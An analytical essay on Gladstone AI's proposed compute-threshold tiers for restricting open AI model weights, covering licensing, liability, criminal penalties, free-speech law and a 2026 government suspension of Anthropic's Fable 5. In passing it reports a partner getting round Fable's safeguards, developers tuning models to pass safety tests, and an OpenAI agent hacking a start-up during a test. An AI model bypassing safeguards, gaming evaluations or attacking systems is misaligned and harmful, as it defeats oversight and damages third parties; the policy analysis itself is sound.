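| Llama 2 70B (Meta) | July 2023 | 70 billion | 2 trillion | 8.4×10^23 | 69% | 2 |
| Llama 3.1 405B (Meta) | July 2024 | 405 billion | 15.6 trillion | 3.8×10^25 | 87% | 4 |
| DeepSeek-V3 (DeepSeek) | December 2024 | 37 billion | 14.8 trillion | 3.3×10^24 | 88% | 3 |
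| Qwen3-4B (Alibaba) | April 2025 | 4 billion | 36 trillion | 8.6×10^23 | 73% | 3, by test score |

Only Llama 2 70B might have been lawful to publish, depending on where in Tier 2 the restriction would start and on who ran the test. Meta reported a score of 68.9%, while the French developer Mistral got 69.9% when it tested the same model. Asking the questions slightly differently could have moved Llama 2 into Tier 3.

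DeepSeek-V3 has 671 billion weights, but it is a "mixture of experts", a design in which each token passes through only some of the weights, in this case 37 billion. Putting 37 billion into the formula gives 3.3×10^24 FLOP, while putting in all 671 billion gives 6×10^25 FLOP and the wrong tier. The lower figure is supported by DeepSeek's report that it used 2.788 million chip-hours on the H800, a version of the H100 for the Chinese market with the same top speed. To perform 3.3×10^24 operations in that time, the chips would have averaged about a third of their top speed, which is believable.

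Llama 3.1 405B and DeepSeek-V3 score within about a point of each other on MMLU, though Meta used more than eleven times as much compute to train its model. Under the example scheme, an American company could have trained DeepSeek-V3 with a licence, but Meta could not have trained Llama 3.1 405B at all. Someone worried about what people might do with the models would have little reason to treat them so differently.

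Outsiders cannot always tell which tier a model belongs in. Mistral published Mistral Large 2, which has 123 billion weights, but did not disclose how much text it was trained on. The model would belong in Tier 3 if it was trained on more than 1.4 trillion tokens, and in Tier 4 if it was trained on more than 13.6 trillion. A regulator with the power to demand records could find out, but a site that hosts models or a customer wondering whether a download is legal would have to guess.

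*LLMs breach a threshold*, a Strange Loop Canon blog post from the days after these releases, called them a reminder that FLOP thresholds were probably a bad idea. People had feared that powerful open models would be like munitions, and now two GPT-4-class models were free to download. The releases are decent evidence that a ban at 10^25 FLOP was too strict for 2024, but weaker evidence against compute thresholds in general, since a higher one would have let both models through.

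### The test-score trigger

The MMLU rule is meant for models that get unusually good results from little compute, such as Alibaba's Qwen3-4B. Compute alone would put the model in Tier 2, but its MMLU score moves it to Tier 3. If Alibaba were an American company, it presumably could not have published the weights of a model in that tier.

Qwen3-4B is also small enough to run on a phone. OpenAI reported an MMLU score of 70% for GPT-3.5, so the trigger is almost exactly at the level of the first ChatGPT, which the public had been using for over a year when the plan came out.

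The low threshold is easier to defend for training than for publication. A licensing threshold marks the point where the government may refuse, so it is reasonable to set it well below the point of danger. An agency can review a Tier 3 training plan and approve it, but publishing the weights seems to be prohibited for the whole tier, whatever the agency finds.

MMLU is also an odd test for this purpose because it measures general knowledge, while the authors worry mainly about attacks and loss of control. A model built specifically to find software flaws might do badly on law and history and stay in Tier 2. A developer who wants to publish also has an incentive to score 69%, and could do so by leaving exam-like material out of the training data. In section 3.2.1.3, the authors warn that people who run evaluations can easily manipulate them.

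Tests wear out, too. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, describe how most AI tests become too easy within years or even months, so that scores bunch near the top and no longer separate good models from better ones. They combine many tests into one scale with this formula:

score = σ(α × (C − D))

In the formula, C is the model's capability, D is the difficulty of the test, σ is an S-shaped curve that rises from 0% to 100%, and α sets how steeply it rises. A model whose capability equals the test's difficulty scores 50%. Models much more capable than that all score close to 100%, so an old test is useless for comparing them. The researchers fitted the formula to 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 tests. On the resulting scale, the original GPT-4 gets 1.60 and GPT-5 gets 2.65, and the best models had been gaining about 0.55 a year.

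A regulator could set its threshold on a scale like this and replace old tests with harder ones without moving the threshold. That would be a clear improvement on 70% in a single exam, but it would still reduce a model to one number. Ho and colleagues find that this hides real differences: some of Anthropic's Claude models did better than the formula predicted on a programming test and worse on one that involves images. A model with middling general ability and excellent virology skills could fall below the threshold. Separate tests of biological and hacking skill make more sense for the dangers that concern Gladstone. *Beyond the Binary* moves further away from fixed numbers and would base decisions about openness on a model's demonstrated safety and the risks of the setting in which people will use it.

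### How fixed thresholds age

Developers keep finding ways to get the same ability from less compute, such as cleaning their training data, changing the model's design and improving the training method. Ho and colleagues estimate that this algorithmic progress makes training about six times more efficient each year.

Apply that rate to GPT-4, which OpenAI released in March 2023 after using an estimated 2.1×10^25 FLOP. A year later, a developer could train an equally capable model with 3.5×10^24 FLOP, which is Tier 3. After two years it would need 5.8×10^23, which is Tier 2. The compute falls below 10^24 after about 1.7 years:

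ln(21) / ln(6) ≈ 1.7

That is around the end of 2024, when DeepSeek published V3. DeepSeek used about three times the compute that the formula predicts for a GPT-4 equivalent, but its model was also better than the original GPT-4.

At first the MMLU rule would make up for the drop. A model as good as GPT-4 scores far above 70%, so if it fell into Tier 2, its score would move it back up to Tier 3. But after three years, the compute needed to train such a model comes to 9.7×10^22 FLOP, just under the bottom of Tier 2, and developers of Tier 1 models do not have to run the test. On these assumptions, a model once classed as too dangerous to train would fall entirely outside the scheme by March 2026.

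The sixfold rate is an average that may not hold for very small training runs, and Ho and colleagues note that their estimates are higher than earlier ones. If efficiency only tripled each year, the scheme would last longer, but still not very long for a law. A GPT-4 equivalent would drop below 10^24 FLOP after 2.8 years and below 10^23 after 4.9.

Progress also shortens the breakout timeline. Suppose a rival has the 1,120 H100s from the earlier calculation and can use each new method as it appears. Training would take 18 months if it started at once. If it waits about six and a half months, it needs only 37% as much compute and can train in less than seven months, so it finishes in just over 13 months with the same chips.

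Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* finds that the best score on its index of AI capabilities grew almost twice as fast in the latest two years as in the two before. The change came in April 2024, a month after Gladstone released its plan. The research group notes that this roughly coincides with the rise of reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before they answer. Much of the computation for those answers happens while people are using the model, so a threshold on training compute doesn't count it.

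The open models show that a model's compute is no longer a close guide to its ability. DeepSeek-V3 scored 88% on MMLU, compared with about 86% for the original GPT-4, using less than a sixth of GPT-4's estimated compute. *My picture of the present in AI*, an essay on an internet forum, attributes perhaps 60% or 80% of AI progress to better algorithms.

Outsiders can only estimate the training compute of many closed models. For example, *Model size scaling in 2023-2031* says Claude Mythos 5 was probably trained with 1.3×10^27 FLOP. An estimate that is wrong by a factor of ten can put a model in the wrong tier, so a regulator would need to see the developer's own records.

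*My picture of the present in AI* points out that better algorithms depend partly on compute. Developers need chips to run the experiments that lead to them. Controls on chips may therefore slow progress even where a limit on single training runs no longer constrains developers much.

### Moving the thresholds

Harris and colleagues expect regulators to set their own thresholds and update them as technology develops. According to TIME, the agency could raise the limit on training once there was enough evidence that the most advanced models were safe, and lower it if existing models turned out to have dangerous capabilities.

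The thresholds would have to fall a lot to keep up with algorithmic progress. If efficiency improved sixfold each year, Tier 3 would have to begin at about 7×10^21 FLOP in December 2026 to cover the same abilities that 10^24 FLOP covered in March 2024. By Nesov's rule of thumb, that is seven H100s running for a month, which plenty of university groups and small companies can afford. An agency created to license a handful of giant developers would end up inspecting thousands of small ones, although Gladstone wants to leave most AI work undisturbed.

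In a passage quoted by TIME, Gladstone AI concedes that controlling compute could become an impractical way to limit the spread of advanced AI if capable models keep getting cheaper to train.

The agency might not have to keep lowering the compute threshold to cover every old capability. If GPT-4's abilities proved harmless, or if defences caught up with them, it could leave the threshold alone and allow cheap equivalents of GPT-4. That seems to be roughly what has happened without any law. But leaving the threshold alone would be a mistake for a model that could help someone make a pathogen. Such help stays dangerous however cheap the model becomes, so a single compute threshold cannot suit both cases.

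If the agency sets a training limit too high, it can lower it and stop the next training run, but lowering a publication limit does nothing about models already released, because nobody can recall them. Lowering a limit is also hard politically, because it outlaws something that companies are already doing legally. Both points favour starting with a low number and raising it later, as the example does. The drawback is several years of lost access to models that probably would have done no harm, a loss the authors do not estimate.

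### Limits on publishing research

The other way to make the thresholds last is to slow improvements in algorithms, which is one purpose of the controls on publishing research in section 4.1.4. TIME reports that the new agency could explore blocking publication of work that makes algorithms more efficient.

The authors worry that important work often happens outside the big companies, and Mowshowitz lists three examples from that section. FlashAttention orders the calculations in a language model so that the chip spends less time fetching data from memory. Direct preference optimization (DPO) is a simpler method of training a model to give the kind of answer people prefer. AutoGPT is a program that lets a finished model break a goal into steps and carry them out one after another.

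FlashAttention, DPO and AutoGPT would not make much difference to a model's FLOP count. FlashAttention raises utilization, so the same arithmetic takes less time and the breakout timeline gets shorter. DPO simplifies a late stage of training that normally accounts for a small part of the total compute. AutoGPT involves no training. Gladstone AI evidently wants to control more than the efficiency gains that undermine its thresholds, and a rule broad enough to cover all three would also cover a great deal of ordinary computer science.

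A cap on compute would also make research into more efficient training more valuable. A company that could not legally use more than 10^25 FLOP would assign its best people to building more capable models within that limit. It might keep the results secret for commercial reasons, as Gladstone AI would prefer, but its competitors would be looking for the same methods. Publishing a model's weights also reveals some of these methods, because users need to know the model's architecture to run it.

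Gladstone admits that blocking this research could harm the American AI industry and might prove unfeasible, TIME reports. Mowshowitz accepts the goal but thinks Gladstone pushes it too far. Blocking the research is the least convincing of Gladstone's answers, because a government can count chips and see whether a file is online, but several people may have the same good idea in the same year, and some of them will be outside its jurisdiction.

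### Mowshowitz's alternative

Mowshowitz accepts the tier system and disputes only the numbers. He calls the example thresholds very aggressive and would raise them all.

| Boundary | Example in the plan | Mowshowitz |
|---|---|---|
| Tier 2 begins | 10^23 FLOP | 10^24 FLOP |
| Tier 3 begins; weights stay private | 10^24 FLOP | At least 10^25, more likely 10^26 FLOP |
| Tier 4 begins; no training | 10^25 FLOP | At least 10^27, more likely 10^28 FLOP |

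His main reason was that GPT-4 already existed, and he saw no practical way to restrict access to models at that level for long. A ban at 10^25 FLOP would either force companies to withdraw products people were using or, if it spared existing models, give their owners a permanent monopoly. He thought one could at least argue for banning the next generation. He also expected low thresholds to make an international agreement harder to reach, since other countries would have to accept the same limits.

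These were more realistic numbers for 2024. By Nesov's rule, 100,000 H100s would have needed ten months to perform 10^27 FLOP, so the outright ban would have affected nobody at the time and only the largest companies soon after. With the publication limit at 10^26, developers could have released all four of the open models in the earlier table. That looks like the better result, given how little harm from those models has come to light so far.

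High compute thresholds become outdated in the same way as low ones, because better algorithms let developers train equally capable models with less compute. If algorithms improve sixfold a year, raising a limit tenfold means that models of a given ability fall below it about 15 months sooner. The hundredfold gap between the plan's publication limit and the one Mowshowitz considered more likely equals about 31 months of progress. At that rate, by October 2026 a developer with 10^24 FLOP could train roughly what took 10^26 when the plan came out.

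## Licences, civil liability and prison terms

In Gladstone's example scheme, a model trained with 3×10^24 FLOP, about as much as DeepSeek used for V3, falls in Tier 3. An American company that wanted to train such a model and post its weights online would have to apply to the proposed Frontier AI Systems Administration (FAISA) before training it. Harris and colleagues ask Congress to create this agency, with "rulemaking and licensing powers", as part of a legal framework meant for four or more years after the plan.

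Existing agencies probably could not set up such a regime on their own. In *Governing AI R&D*, Mark and Scher (2025) expect American courts to apply the major questions doctrine to licences for AI models. Under that doctrine, an agency needs clear authorisation from Congress before it claims a power of great economic or political importance. Mark and Scher favour restricting dangerous models, which may incline them to find restrictions lawful.

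### Applying for a licence

TIME reports that companies would need permission both to train a model above the threshold and to deploy it. American nuclear regulation has a similar structure, with one permit to build a reactor and another to run it. An applicant risks paying for the first stage and then being turned down at the second. Mark and Scher therefore want regulators to specify what a developer is entitled to and when that entitlement begins. If permission to train gave the company a right to deploy on certain terms, the government could not take that right away without a fair procedure.

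Section 4.1.3.5 of the plan lists the conditions that FAISA would attach to the licence. Gladstone calls them "responsible AI development and adoption" (RADA) safeguards, and Harris and colleagues would derive them from the same contingency planning as the thresholds. Mowshowitz found them mostly reasonable, provided the thresholds were set properly. He understands a licence of this type to govern how a company trains, monitors and deploys its model. He writes that one condition would obviously be to stop others from stealing the weights, which would imply not publishing them either.

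If the company sought an exception on the grounds that its model is safe, it would have little evidence to use. The Decoder's *Ban on open source AI models* reports that Gladstone AI advises regulators not to rely on safety tests, because a developer that knows the questions can superficially adjust a model to pass. Mowshowitz suggests separating the testers from the developers and keeping the details of the tests secret. That would make cheating harder, but Gladstone AI also warns in section 3.2.1 of its plan that tests cannot predict what further capabilities will emerge. An applicant would therefore have to prove that its model lacks dangerous capabilities, using tests that the agency had been advised to distrust.

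The agency might also be slow. Mark and Scher worry that ordinary administrative procedure cannot keep up with AI. A company that sells access to its model loses some revenue while it waits, but for a company that wants to publish its model, a better open model may make publication pointless after a year.

### Conditions a publisher cannot meet

A company that hosts its model can monitor and repair it as a licence might require, but it cannot do so for copies on other people's machines. Nobel, Rozenshtein and Sharma argue in *Untangling AI Openness* that developers of the most advanced open models could not have met the requirements of SB 1047, a Californian safety bill that the governor vetoed in 2024, because they could not update copies that others had downloaded or prevent harmful uses. They add that governments never came close to outlawing open-source software as such, whereas several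 AI proposals would in practice have ruled out open release of some models.

The duty to keep weights secure would be a poor substitute for an explicit rule against publishing them. A company could argue that a security duty covers only theft and leaks, and that it kept the weights secure until it decided to release them. If Congress wants to forbid publication, it should say so in the statute, especially if violators can go to prison.

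If the company publishes the weights anyway, FAISA could suspend its licence, which might stop it from training another model. But no penalty can recall the copies, so the civil and criminal penalties have to deter the company from publishing in the first place.

### Who pays for the harm

Section 4.2.1 of the plan would let victims sue the creators of AI systems for money. According to Mowshowitz, the plan would give creators a duty of care to prevent inadvertent harm, prevent infiltration of other people's systems, safeguard the "algorithmic configurations" of advanced AI, including weights, and maintain security against unauthorised use.

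Under a duty of care, a developer that took reasonable precautions would normally not have to pay if something still went wrong. But Mowshowitz describes the section as strict liability, which makes a developer pay for the harm its model causes however careful it was.

The two descriptions are consistent if the rules differ between developers. Mowshowitz reports that a developer could opt into Tier 3 with a model that did not belong there, and so be protected from strict liability. It seems, then, that developers under Tier 3 rules would be liable for carelessness, and those outside them for all the harm their models did. Mowshowitz saw this as a possible alternative to very low compute thresholds, because developers would judge for themselves whether a model was dangerous and pay if they were wrong.

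This is a sensible bargain for a company that sells access to its model, but it offers nothing to a developer that wants to publish its model's weights. Protection comes with the Tier 3 duties, which include keeping the weights secure, so the developer would have to give up publishing them to get it.

The change from current law would be large. Nobel and colleagues explain that someone who suffers a purely financial loss generally cannot recover it under tort law, the law of civil wrongs, and that open-source licences almost always disclaim liability. A developer can also argue that it had no control over what strangers did with the model. If many people have modified the model, a victim may be unable to show whose version caused the damage. Nobel and colleagues conclude that the kind of release that is hardest to reverse may carry the least legal risk.

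They also find that current law discourages useful disclosures. Internal safety tests and operating records help outsiders check a model, but a victim's lawyers can also use them to claim negligence. A developer concerned only with lawsuits would publish the weights and withhold the test results. Gladstone's liability rules would make publishing the weights much riskier, but they might not make developers any more willing to disclose their tests.

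### Liability below Tier 3

Liability could also stop a company from publishing a model that the law allowed it to publish. Imagine a Tier 2 model whose release would bring its developer $2 million in new business and goodwill, and would be worth $50 million to the people who used it. The developer sees one chance in a thousand that somebody will use the model to do $5 billion of damage, for which a court would hold the developer strictly liable. Its expected liability is:

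0.001 × $5 billion = $5 million

The developer would lose $3 million on average by publishing, so it keeps the weights private, even though the expected benefit to everyone is about ten times the expected harm. The figures are invented, but a real developer would face the same imbalance, because it would receive only a small part of the benefit from giving a model away and could have to pay for all the damage.

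The calculation changes if the developer cannot pay the full damages. A start-up with $20 million in assets can lose at most $20 million, so the same risk costs it only $20,000 on average, which is too little to stop it from publishing. Strict liability for catastrophes would therefore restrain Meta much more than it would restrain a small company with an equally dangerous model.

Small developers have more to fear from ordinary lawsuits. Nobel and colleagues point out that individuals and small teams can't afford litigation, and warn that a blunt liability rule could deter newcomers and strengthen the big companies. A $1 million claim might close a volunteer project that would have won in court.

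Compulsory insurance might help with the start-up, because an insurer would charge it about $5 million to cover the full risk, whatever its assets. Mowshowitz notes that Gladstone's proposal does not mention insurance, an idea he credits to the economist Robin Hanson. But insurers set prices from past claims, and there are none for AI catastrophes. If insurers refused to cover open models, compulsory insurance would amount to a ban on them.

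Nobel and colleagues suggest a narrower form of liability, in which courts or legislators could remove some of the usual defences for developers who recklessly release high-risk components, perhaps only where people suffer physical or emotional harm. Courts or legislators could also protect developers who disclose what outsiders need for an audit. Narrower liability would fit Gladstone's concern about mass-casualty attacks better than strict liability for every kind of damage.

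### Which acts would be felonies

In American federal law, a felony is a crime that can carry more than a year in prison. Mowshowitz gives the main public account of the felonies in section 4.2.2, where Gladstone AI argues that the stakes justify criminal penalties for sufficiently brazen or damaging violations. He readily accepts this for people who wilfully ignore a direct order to stop, but is less comfortable with making it a felony to breach "the conditions", presumably those of a licence. He calls this potentially vague and wants it defined more precisely.

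His objection is a good one. A licence could contain hundreds of requirements, from keeping the weights off the internet to filing reports on time, and a law that made every breach a felony would make late filing a felony too. American courts can also strike down a criminal law if ordinary people cannot tell what it forbids. Congress could avoid both problems by listing the few conditions whose breach is a crime and punishing other breaches with fines. A ban on publishing the weights would be one of the easiest conditions to define.

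The required state of mind is also partly unsettled. Wilfully ignoring an order requires knowing about it, but a violation can be "damaging" when the person responsible was only careless. Where a federal criminal statute does not mention knowledge, courts usually presume that prosecutors must prove the defendant knew the facts that made the act a crime. In *Staples v. United States* (1994), which concerned a man whose rifle had been altered to fire automatically, the Supreme Court held that the government had to prove he knew what the rifle could do, though not that he knew the law.

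It is unclear whether publishing weights would be a crime in itself. In their executive summary, Harris and colleagues propose only a "criminal and civil liability regime", which "could include" measures such as determining culpability "across all levels of the AI supply chain". TIME uses the phrase "jail time" to describe the separate recommendation to consider outlawing publication. Stability AI reads the proposal as making it a crime to develop or distribute a covered model without a licence.

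Each version would apply to different people. A criminal ban on publishing weights would apply to everyone, while a licence condition would bind only licence holders. A ban on unlicensed distribution would cover other people who pass the weights on, but might not cover the licensed company that released them.

### Three people who might be prosecuted

The company from the start of this section is the easiest case. It knew how much compute it had used, held a licence and released the weights deliberately. It would have failed in its duty to safeguard the weights and, if the licence clearly covered publication, breached the licence conditions. If FAISA had told it not to publish, it would also have disobeyed a direct order. A court cannot imprison a company, so the statute would need to specify whether guilt falls on the chief executive who approved the release, the engineer who uploaded the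 file, or both. The threat of punishment would probably deter a company with offices and executives in the United States, because it has a lot to lose.

Suppose the company deletes the file after a day, but a hobbyist who had already downloaded it uploads it to another site. The hobbyist did not create the model and has no licence to breach, so only an offence of publishing or distributing would apply. Prosecutors might struggle to prove that the hobbyist knew it was a Tier 3 model, particularly if the company never disclosed the model's training compute or someone had renamed the file. Yet this upload could matter more than the original, because it might keep the model available.

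Prosecuting everyone who shares a model as popular as Llama would be hopeless. Acting against the sites that host the files would be more practical. Nobel and colleagues raise the possibility of holding hosts liable for misuse they could have foreseen and prevented, but warn that this could discourage companies from providing services that developers need.

The hardest case is a researcher who fine-tunes a permitted model past 70% on MMLU, the knowledge test in the example scheme. Llama 2 70B scored about a point below that threshold, so a university team could accidentally push it over by training it further on medical questions. The team would then have a Tier 3 model, and posting it online could be a crime.

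*On Regulating Downstream AI Developers* (Williams, Schuett and Anderljung, 2025) cites a review of techniques for improving a finished model. Most of them raised test scores by more than a fivefold increase in training compute would have done, and many by more than a twentyfold increase. Fine-tuning typically cost less than 1% as much as the original training. If a model took 5×10^23 FLOP to train, a fivefold gain would make it about as good as one trained with 2.5×10^24, which is well inside Tier 3. The extra training might add less than 5×10^21 FLOP, too little to take the model over the compute threshold for that tier.

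If the law required researchers to run MMLU before sharing a modified Tier 2 model, they would at least know what to do, and the test costs little to run. Without that duty, *Staples* suggests that prosecutors would have to prove the researcher knew the score, so people could protect themselves by never running the test. Exempting fine-tuning altogether would open a bigger loophole, because a company could publish a model that scored 69% and let outsiders fine-tune it past the threshold.

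Williams and colleagues write about British and European law, but their approach would help here. They say the law should ideally regulate people who modify models only if the changes are likely to raise the risk to an unacceptable level and the rules would meaningfully reduce it. Neither condition holds for this researcher. A slightly better exam score is no sign of danger, and anyone else could download the original model and repeat the work, so a felony conviction would be very hard to justify.

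Williams and colleagues expect governments will need to make original developers deal with the risks of later modification. For open weights, this could restore the deterrent effect of strict liability, because a developer responsible for what others might do with its model would have a reason not to publish one close to the Tier 3 threshold.

### Are weights speech?

The First Amendment to the US Constitution bars Congress from abridging "the freedom of speech", and American courts have treated some computer code as speech. The best-known case is *Bernstein v. Department of Justice*. In the 1990s Daniel Bernstein, a mathematician, wanted to publish an encryption program called Snuffle and a paper explaining it, but the government required a licence because it classed such software as a munition. A district court ruled for him. In 1999 a panel of the Ninth Circuit, a federal appeals court,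 agreed that his source code was protected, but did not extend the protection to object code, which machines run. The court then granted a rehearing and withdrew the panel's opinion, so the opinion is not binding precedent.

Other appeals courts took a middle position. In *Junger v. Daley* (2000), the Sixth Circuit held that source code is protected speech, but that courts should consider what the code can do when weighing the government's reasons for regulating it. *Universal City Studios v. Corley* (2001) is closer to Gladstone's proposal. The defendants had posted a program that broke the encryption on DVDs. The Second Circuit accepted that code can be partly expressive but still upheld an order against posting the program.

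Mark and Scher think the First Amendment probably protects the algorithms that developers use to train a model but not the weights. People write, read and argue about training algorithms, but nobody discusses a model number by number. The weights are more like object code because they are instructions to a machine. They compare an AI model to a skyscraper, whose plans communicate ideas between architects and builders but whose lift shafts are not protected as speech.

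*Bernstein* gives this argument little support, because the argument relies on what a withdrawn opinion left out. A stronger argument is that most people download weights to use them rather than read them. But some researchers publish weights so that colleagues can check a finding, which is close to what Bernstein wanted to do with Snuffle. A court might well treat a university's release differently from Meta's.

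Mark and Scher also describe the opposing argument that, unlike a lift shaft, which expresses nothing, a language model has the function of producing language, so its functional parts may be inseparable from its expressive ones. Michael Paradis, whom Nobel and colleagues cite, argues that rules aimed at language models should face strict scrutiny. Most laws fail this test, which requires the government to show that a restriction is narrowly designed to serve a compelling interest. Alan Rozenshtein, one of Nobel's co-authors, argued in 2024 that there is no general right to distribute weights, but their joint article is more cautious and calls the constitutional position unclear.

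Users also have a First Amendment claim against a ban on publishing weights, because it would deprive some of them of a tool for writing and reading. Mark and Scher expect courts to protect text that a person creates with a language model. The First Amendment also protects people who want to receive speech, and in *Lamont v. Postmaster General* (1965) the Supreme Court upheld Americans' right to receive foreign political propaganda by post. Most of the affected users could use a hosted model instead, so the claim is strongest for those whom hosting companies turn away.

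If weights did count as speech, the form of the restriction would matter. Courts are especially hostile to prior restraints, which stop speech before anyone has heard it. Mark and Scher say the government can justify an outright ban on publication only by showing a direct, immediate and irreparable threat. They expect courts to apply this test to a scheme for classifying AI research, which would make Gladstone's proposed limits on publishing more efficient training methods hard to defend. But they think a licensing system for models would probably survive as an "administrative" prior restraint, because it would give developers procedural protections.

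In *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965), a film censorship case, the Supreme Court required the censor to decide quickly, to go to court to stop a film, and to carry the burden of proof there. Courts require less demanding procedures for permit rules unrelated to the content of speech, and the government would surely argue that a compute threshold is such a rule. But a system that required developers to prove their models safe to a slow agency would be difficult to defend under *Freedman*.

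The example scheme is also harder to defend as licensing if no applicant could ever get permission to publish a Tier 3 model. The government could try to defend it as a general ban on distributing a dangerous product, as in *Corley*, but would have a better case if FAISA could approve the release of particular models.

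## Interim measures and emergency powers

Congress would have to create FAISA, and Harris and colleagues put that permanent regime four or more years away. AI was moving so fast, they wrote, that "an ordinary policymaking process could be overtaken by events" before its policies took effect, so they asked the executive branch to impose temporary safeguards within one to three years. They also proposed emergency powers for incidents too sudden for even a working licensing agency to handle.

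The release of Llama 3.1 405B supports Gladstone AI's point about speed. Meta published the model, which falls in the top tier of the example scheme, about four months after the plan came out. A licensing law would have come too late to stop it, and so would almost any measure on Gladstone's own interim timetable.

### Safeguards without a new law

Section 1.3 of the plan builds on policies some developers had already written for themselves, such as Anthropic's responsible scaling policy, which calls for stronger safeguards as models become more dangerous. Gladstone would make rules like these compulsory and extend them across the AI supply chain. Under section 1.4, an interagency task force would oversee the rules and prepare the move to the permanent regime. Mowshowitz reads section 1.3.2 as proposing mostly the same system for the interim as for the permanent regime.

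A restriction on open weights could take effect years before Congress voted on one. Edouard Harris told VentureBeat that early controls on open releases were part of "stabilization", his name for the first stage of the plan. If the interim rules copied the permanent ones, the restriction on publishing Tier 3 weights would presumably apply from the start.

The executive would need a legal basis for these measures. According to Mowshowitz, section 1.3.1 mentions four laws that might provide one, with the caveat that they might not apply. The only one he names is the Defense Production Act, a Cold War law that lets the president direct private industry for national defence. The Mercatus Center, a free-market research group, notes that President Biden had already relied on the act for the testing and reporting requirements in his 2023 executive order.

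Requiring a company to report on its model is a much smaller step than forbidding it to publish one. LawAI, a legal research institute, distinguishes two powers in the act's first title. The government can move its own orders to the front of the queue, which is well established, or compel contracts and allocate goods, which goes much further. Both powers get things to where the government needs them. Publishing weights doesn't use up a scarce supply, because everyone can have a copy, so it is hard to see what the government would be allocating. The penalties are also light by Gladstone's standards, since wilfully disobeying an order under the act carries at most a year in prison, just short of a felony.

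### If the companies had to volunteer

If the executive finds no usable authority, the plan would have the government call on developers to adopt the safeguards voluntarily and to pause training at 10^26 FLOP. The government would also ask for cooperation from cloud companies, which rent computers to many developers and are well placed to notice an unusually large training run.

Mowshowitz did not believe the major developers would agree to such a pause without much stronger evidence that they needed one, and he expected the same of the cloud companies. He thought other developers might voluntarily match Anthropic's and OpenAI's safety policies, but he cited Meta as a reason the government might have to enforce them.

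He was right about the pause. Developers kept going, and the outside estimate for Claude Mythos 5 is 13 times the proposed limit. This fits Gladstone AI's own view that competition pushes the leading companies to invest in capabilities at the expense of safety. A company under that pressure is unlikely to stop while its rivals carry on.

Even a successful pause would have done little to restrict open weights, because it applied only to training runs starting at 100 times the Tier 3 compute threshold. Meta trained Llama 3.1 405B with less than half the compute that would have triggered the pause, so it could have complied and still published the model. Only the voluntary safeguards could have limited publication, and Meta, which planned to build open-source AGI, had less reason than other developers to accept such a limit.

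### The powers in section 4.2.3

The emergency powers are part of the permanent regime. In their executive summary, Harris and colleagues reserve them for "dangerous and fast-moving" incidents that could do irreversible harm to national security. The plan's warning indicators would help officials recognise such incidents.

As Mowshowitz describes the measures, the government could suspend a company's licence, order it to halt particular abilities of a model or take precautions, and at the extreme declare a general moratorium. A company could later sue for its economic losses if the order proved unjustified. He writes that emergency powers should always make people nervous, and he dislikes how the proposal frames these, but he wants the government to be able to make a company stand down while everyone works out what is happening.

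It is unclear whether a planned release of weights would count as an incident. When a company announces that it will upload a model next week, nothing has gone wrong yet. But nobody could undo the upload, so an agency could plausibly treat the announcement as an emergency.

The right to compensation is a sensible check, since the federal government is normally immune from claims for damages unless a statute allows them. But it would protect hosted models better than open ones. A company that sells access can calculate its lost revenue, while one that gives its weights away may have lost very little. Most of the harm from mistakenly blocking an open release would fall on the people who would have used the model, and they would apparently have no claim, so the government could owe very little.

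### Eighteen days without Fable 5

In June 2026 the government acted much as section 4.2.3 describes, but without such a statute. Anthropic had released Claude Fable 5 to the public early that month. Its safeguards blocked certain requests about hacking and biology, while Mythos 5 was a version with some safeguards removed, meant for selected institutions (Wingrove and Metz, 2026, *Anthropic’s Mythos 5 AI model cleared by U.S. for wider use*).

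Anthropic received an order at 5:21 pm on Friday 12 June to cut off every foreign national, including its own foreign employees, from both models, according to its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). It had roughly 90 minutes to comply, says the law firm Spencer Fane in *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026). Anthropic could not reliably sort its users by nationality in that time, so it switched both models off for everyone.

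The government and Anthropic disagreed about the danger. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) gives the government's account as told by David Sacks, the former White House AI adviser: a trusted partner, reportedly Amazon, had found a way round Fable's safeguards, and Anthropic had refused to fix the problem or withdraw the model. Anthropic replied that the technique had turned up a few minor, already known software flaws, and that other public models could find them too. More than 80 security executives and experts supported Anthropic in an open letter, the Miami Herald reported. Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the export-control bureau, said when questioned that the order was based on the government's own evaluation of the risks, according to S&P Global.

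Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick issued the order as an "is informed" letter, a private notice telling a company that it now needs a licence for a particular export. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* notes that his department had used such letters fairly regularly, but against specific buyers of chips and chip-making equipment in China. According to the law firm Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), Lutnick cited both a section of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 that allows interim controls on emerging technologies and a regulation meant to keep goods from military-intelligence users in countries such as China and Russia.

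Neither ground fitted the order well. The regulation concerns particular countries, but the order covered foreigners from everywhere. The department also had to treat using a hosted model as an export, although the user receives only an answer. It had said in three advisory opinions between 2009 and 2014 that remote use of software was not an export, as Mayer Brown points out. In January, the House of Representatives had passed a bill to extend the law to remote access, which suggests its members thought existing law did not cover it. Legion LegalTech, an Anthropic customer, sued on 23 June, arguing that the order exceeded the government's authority.

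Lutnick let some trusted partners return to Mythos 5 on 26 June and lifted the controls on both models on 30 June, 18 days after imposing them. Customers would get Fable 5 back the next day, according to Axios' *Trump administration lifts restrictions on Anthropic's Fable 5* (2026). MeriTalk reports that Anthropic had agreed to stronger safeguards against hacking and closer cooperation with the government, but Axios said it was unclear exactly what the company had changed.

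The letter stopped the model quickly, and wilful violations of the export statute can bring up to 20 years in prison. But it lacked the limits that Gladstone's proposal would at least partly supply. There was no public test for when the government could act, and no provision for compensating Anthropic if the government acted wrongly. The export statute also exempts most decisions under it from the usual form of judicial review. Four House members had to ask, in a letter published by Rep. Liccardo's office (2026), what the criteria were for restoring access and who would decide.

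Anthropic said the government should be able to block unsafe deployments through a transparent and fair statutory process. Rozenshtein likewise wants Congress to set standards. He sees reason for suspicion in this case because the Pentagon was already feuding with Anthropic and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth publicly celebrated the order. The episode supports the authors' belief that officials will want to act before Congress does. It also supports Mowshowitz's worry, because a written trigger helps only if officials respect it.

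Members of Congress have since made at least one proposal for a statutory power. DW's *US floats AI 'kill switch' to stop rogue AI models* (2026) reports that Representatives Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran introduced an AI Kill Switch Act in July, after an OpenAI agent hacked a start-up during a test.

### A request to OpenAI

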